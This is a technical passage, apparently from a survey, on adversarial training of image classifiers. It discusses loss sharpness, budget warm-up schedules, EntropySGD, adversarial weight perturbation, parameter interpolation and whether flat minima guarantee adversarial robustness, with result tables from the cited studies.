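With an attack, the worst error is |b|(|a| + ε), which is zero only if b = 0. The previous endpoint is no longer a minimum, so training continues until b reaches zero. The sharpness is then (|a| + ε)², which Feng and Paudice prove is at most of order η + ε² for small enough step sizes, provided training never lands on a point where the gradient or curvature jumps. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit 2/η is 200, while the sharpness at a = b = 0 is 0.01.

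The parameter b is also the slope of the prediction with respect to the input. At a = 0, a large b makes the model vulnerable to attack and the loss sharp in the parameters. Adversarial training reduces b and so removes both problems. But because the target is zero, this model can ignore its input without losing accuracy, whereas a classifier must use its input. Feng and Paudice leave a general explanation for networks to future work.

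### What does the fixed-example Hessian leave out?

Both studies hold the adversarial examples fixed when they compute the Hessian. In logistic regression, this leaves out sε∇²‖w‖, the curvature from the norm of w. That term was the main source of sharpness at large budgets in the earlier example with overlapping classes.

Neural networks have a similar missing term. When the worst input is a smooth maximum inside the budget, it moves by −H⁻¹M times a small parameter change, where H and M are the input and mixed second derivatives introduced earlier. Differentiating the parameter gradient while accounting for this movement gives

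full Hessian = fixed-example Hessian − MᵀH⁻¹M

At such a maximum, the loss curves downward in every input direction, so H is negative definite and the extra term can only add curvature. The fixed-example sharpness is therefore a lower bound on the full sharpness.

There is no missing term without an attack. For exact attacks, including the term could only widen the gap that Liu and colleagues found between ordinary and adversarial training. But it could change the ranking of networks trained with different nonzero budgets and weaken the decline that Feng and Paudice observed.

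The fixed-example Hessian also does not capture corners in the loss. The loss ½w² + |w| has curvature 1 on both sides of its corner at zero. This is below the limit of 2/η = 4 for a step size of η = 0.5, so curvature alone should not prevent convergence. But if gradient descent reaches w = 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and −1/3 forever. The two-parameter model has the same kind of corner at a = 0. Corners could explain why a network's loss oscillates while its measured sharpness is well below 2/η.

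### The same classifier can have different sharpness

Suppose a model has two layers with one positive weight each, v and w, so that an input of 1 gets the score vw. If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(vw − 1)², every pair with vw = 1 is a minimum. The sharpness at such a minimum is v² + w². It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both models give the same score for every input.

The same rescaling works in ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, so the input gradients and robust accuracy also stay the same. The sharpness, however, can change greatly. Liu and colleagues mention this as an objection to the idea that flat minima generalize better.

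Batch normalization allows another kind of rescaling. It divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, so multiplying the layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves the output almost unchanged but reduces the curvature with respect to those weights to about a hundredth. The ResNet18 networks that Liu and colleagues compared use batch normalization, so differences in weight size could account for some of the differences in sharpness between budgets. Dividing the eigenvalues by the loss does not correct for this.

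Sharpness still matters for optimization, because gradient descent updates the actual weights and its stability depends on their scale. But sharpness alone can't show how robust the resulting classifier is.

### Increasing the budget during training

Liu and colleagues gradually increased the budget to make early training easier. If a training period has T epochs, the budget at epoch t is

linear: ε_max·t/T

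cosine: ½ε_max·(1 − cos(πt/T))

Both schedules stop increasing when they reach the target. On CIFAR-10, the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255, so the budget reached its target halfway through each period.

In a second version, called periodic adversarial scheduling, they reset the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. They saved a model at the end of each period and combined the three models' predictions. The table shows clean accuracy and then the lowest average accuracy under any of their five attacks. VGG is another standard image network.

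| Network and method | Constant budget | Cosine schedule | Linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, final model | 81.38% / 42.74% | 81.57% / 43.84% | 81.45% / 44.31% |
| ResNet18, three models | 79.00% / 49.02% | 80.10% / 49.46% | 79.74% / 49.32% |
| VGG, final model | 71.75% / 41.35% | 74.94% / 41.12% | 76.44% / 41.61% |
| VGG, three models | 71.67% / 43.44% | 76.09% / 44.20% | 78.12% / 44.37% |

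For ResNet18, resetting the learning rate and combining three models adds 6.3 points of robust accuracy at a constant budget. Scheduling the budget as well adds less than half a point more. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from avoiding robust overfitting, since the single models come from the end of a 200-epoch run. The ensemble takes no longer to train, but each prediction requires running three networks.

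For VGG, introducing the perturbation budget gradually mainly improves clean accuracy, by up to 6.5 points. The cosine schedule lowers the final model's robust accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

Budget warm-up helped most in small networks on MNIST. With a constant budget of 0.4, the two narrowest networks failed to converge, but both warm-up schedules produced competitive results. Warming up the learning rate instead did not reliably help. At the lowest rate it did worse than budget warm-up, and at higher rates some runs failed to converge. These results fit the earlier finding that large budgets make it hard for training to leave its starting region, and they do not depend on whether the final minimum is flat.

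### EntropySGD

EntropySGD replaces the loss at each parameter setting with a smooth combination of the losses around it. For an adversarial loss L_ε, Kanai and colleagues minimize

−log ∫ exp(−L_ε(θ′) − ½γ‖θ − θ′‖²) dθ′

The integral gives more weight to parameters θ′ that have low loss and are close to θ. The constant γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The gradient of this objective is γ times the difference between θ and the weighted average of θ′, so each update moves the parameters toward that average.

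Kanai and colleagues prove that the new objective's gradient is Lipschitz on bounded sets even if the original loss has corners. The objective's Hessian is γI − γ²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of θ′ under the same weights. Since Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the sharpness of the new objective is at most γ. For example, if the original loss is |θ| and γ = 1, the new objective's slope does not jump at zero, and its second derivative there is 0.53. The original adversarial loss may still be sharp at the parameters that training reaches, because this limit applies only to the new objective.

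A network has too many parameters for the average to be computed exactly, so the experiments used 20 or 30 inner steps to approximate it. The table shows mean robust accuracy over three runs at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the weights during training.

| Network and test | Adversarial training | With EntropySGD | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
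| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.72% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 27.66% | 28.69% | 30.95% | 30.9% |

All the methods used early stopping, so the gains from EntropySGD come on top of it. Kanai and colleagues chose the stopping point by PGD accuracy on the test images, which may slightly inflate every result.

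EntropySGD also sped up training, as expected if a smoother objective is easier to optimize. But on CIFAR-10, its final accuracy was lower on the training images and higher on the test images. Better optimization alone should improve the fit to the training data, so the final gain looks more like regularization. Moving toward an average of nearby parameters may also help, as averaging weights over time does, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

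### Adversarial weight perturbation

Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed AWP in 2020 to flatten the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters. Each update has three parts:

1. Find adversarial inputs for the current weights.
2. Change the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on those inputs.
3. Compute the gradient at the changed weights and apply it to the original ones.

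A weight change of length ρ can raise the loss by about ρ times the length of the parameter gradient. Where the gradient is zero, the largest increase is about ½ρ² times the sharpness. AWP therefore penalizes both large parameter gradients and high curvature. It limits the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers alone does not avoid the penalty.

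In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, AWP improved ResNet-18 by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 but took longer to train than EntropySGD. The gain is more direct evidence that flattening helps than the budget schedules provide, because AWP trains against a rise in the loss around the current weights. But training with perturbed weights also makes the training data harder to fit. Adding EntropySGD reduced this underfitting on CIFAR-10, so the two methods' effects are not identical.

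### Smooth activation functions

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function removes the corners ReLU creates in the clean loss, but the gradient still jumps when the attack switches from one perturbation to another.

At least three of the four networks that Feng and Paudice tested used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The sharpness of these networks still rose and then declined with oscillations, so this pattern does not require ReLU's corners.

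The effect of smooth activations on robust accuracy is harder to isolate. Qin and colleagues used softplus in every method they compared on CIFAR-10, so their results can't be used to compare it with ReLU. A smooth activation also changes the input gradients that the attack follows, so a gain could come from stronger adversarial examples during training as well as from a smoother loss in the parameters.

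### Parameter interpolation

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, tried to reduce oscillation and overfitting by combining the parameters from consecutive epochs. After epoch n, their method, PIAT, sets the parameters to

λ × previous parameters + (1 − λ) × new parameters,  with  λ = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

The next epoch starts from the result. This differs from methods that average the weights separately and leave the training run itself unchanged.

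Each epoch starts from the previous average, so interpolation keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of the epoch's change to the weights. That fraction is 82% after the first epoch, 13% after epoch 60 and 7% after epoch 120. PIAT therefore acts partly like an extra learning-rate decay on top of the ordinary schedule.

The full method also uses a regularizer, NMSE, which encourages the class scores for clean and adversarial images to point in the same direction. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD.

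| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.33% | 41.36% |
| TRADES | 48.04% | 46.80% |
| PIAT with NMSE | 48.80% | 47.97% |

At the final checkpoint, PIAT with NMSE beats ordinary adversarial training by 6.6 points. Early stopping recovers 5.0 points for ordinary training, and the gap between the two methods' best checkpoints is 2.5 points. Most of the 6.6-point gain therefore comes from avoiding robust overfitting.

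Results for a larger network, WRN-32-10, show the effects of interpolation and the regularizer separately. On CIFAR-10, interpolation alone raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.77% to 52.80%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.78% to 48.35%. Adding the NMSE regularizer raised the AutoAttack result to 53.83%. On CIFAR-100, interpolation alone raised accuracy much more, from 23.99% to 29.47%. Interpolation also worked well with other losses on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy with TRADES, for example, from 50.38% to 53.73%.

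Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that when λ is close to 1, the interpolated model's predictions stay close to the previous model's. This would explain smaller changes between epochs, but it does not show that the resulting minimum is flatter or generalizes better. Staying close to the previous model does not help if that model has already overfitted.

### Do flat minima generalize better under attack?

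In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness by how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights change. They used two measures, the average rise over random weight changes and the rise under the worst change. Models with flatter adversarial losses tended to generalize better under attack. Flatness also decreased during robust overfitting, so early stopping selected flatter models.

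The flatness measures in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* are designed to be scale-invariant, which addresses the objection about rescaling layers, but the model's confidence can still affect them. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 doesn't change any predicted class, but it changes the cross-entropy loss and how steeply it rises. A model that becomes more overconfident as it overfits could therefore look less flat, even if curvature didn't cause the overfitting.

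The correlation also holds across methods that change much more than flatness, including weight decay and additional training data. These methods might improve generalization and flatten the loss independently. AWP tests cause and effect better because it perturbs the weights directly. It reduced robust overfitting but did not eliminate it, so flattening seems to help but not to address every cause.

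### Can flatness guarantee robustness?

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied a more direct link between curvature in the parameters and robustness to input changes. They focused on the network's last layer, which turns a vector of features h into class scores. With two classes and weight vector w, the curvature of the loss is

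in the weights: s(1 − s)‖h‖₂²

in the features: s(1 − s)‖w‖₂²

Relative flatness multiplies the curvature in the weights by ‖w‖₂², giving s(1 − s)‖w‖₂²‖h‖₂². This value stays the same if w becomes ten times as large and h a tenth as large. Dividing it by ‖h‖₂² gives the curvature in the features, so a measurement in parameter space can limit how sharply the loss curves as the features change. Extending this limit to input perturbations also requires a bound on how quickly the features change with the input.

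Curvature alone is not enough to tell which side of the decision boundary an example is on. If w and h are parallel, relative flatness equals m²s(1 − s). It is 0.0045 at margins of both 10 and −10, so a confidently wrong prediction can be just as flat as a confidently correct one. It peaks at 0.44, at margins of about 2.4 and −2.4.

This fits the main conclusion of *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, that flatness implies local but not global robustness. For a model to stay robust farther from the data, its loss must curve sharply somewhere away from the data. In the paper's experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

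Even the local guarantee needs a condition on the gradient. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) shows that one of the paper's certificates wrongly assumes that each example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the average loss. Yamada and colleagues' sharpness theorem makes the same assumption.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for a label-1 example by 0.00232, but the certificate's formula allows for an increase of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 as much. For a permitted loss increase of 0.0001, the formula certifies perturbations up to 0.0299, although a perturbation of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than that.

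The first-order term missing from the certificate is also large in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images along the loss gradient by 0.1% of their length. The missing term was typically 10.6 times the certificate's quadratic term, and the true loss increase exceeded the quadratic term for every image in every network.

Opazo's corrected bound for a feature perturbation of length r is

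loss increase ≤ r‖g‖₂ + q²r²/8

where g is the gradient of the loss in the features and q is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. With two classes, this gives the earlier quadratic upper bound on the logistic loss when the perturbation points in the worst direction. A small gradient and limited curvature can together guarantee that the loss stays low near an example. Low curvature alone cannot.

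The certificate also uses an upper bound on relative flatness. This bound can grow without limit when adding the same vector to every class's weights, even though the probabilities and the exact relative flatness stay the same because all the scores change equally. Subtracting the average class weight vector from each class's weights makes the bound independent of the added vector.

The ambiguity also affects training. In 45 paired tests, Opazo started with two representations of the same classifier and took one training step from each, using the upper bound as a regularizer. The resulting classifiers differed, but centering the regularizer kept their predictions aligned. A change in robustness after training with the uncentered bound could therefore depend on the initial representation as well as on flatness.
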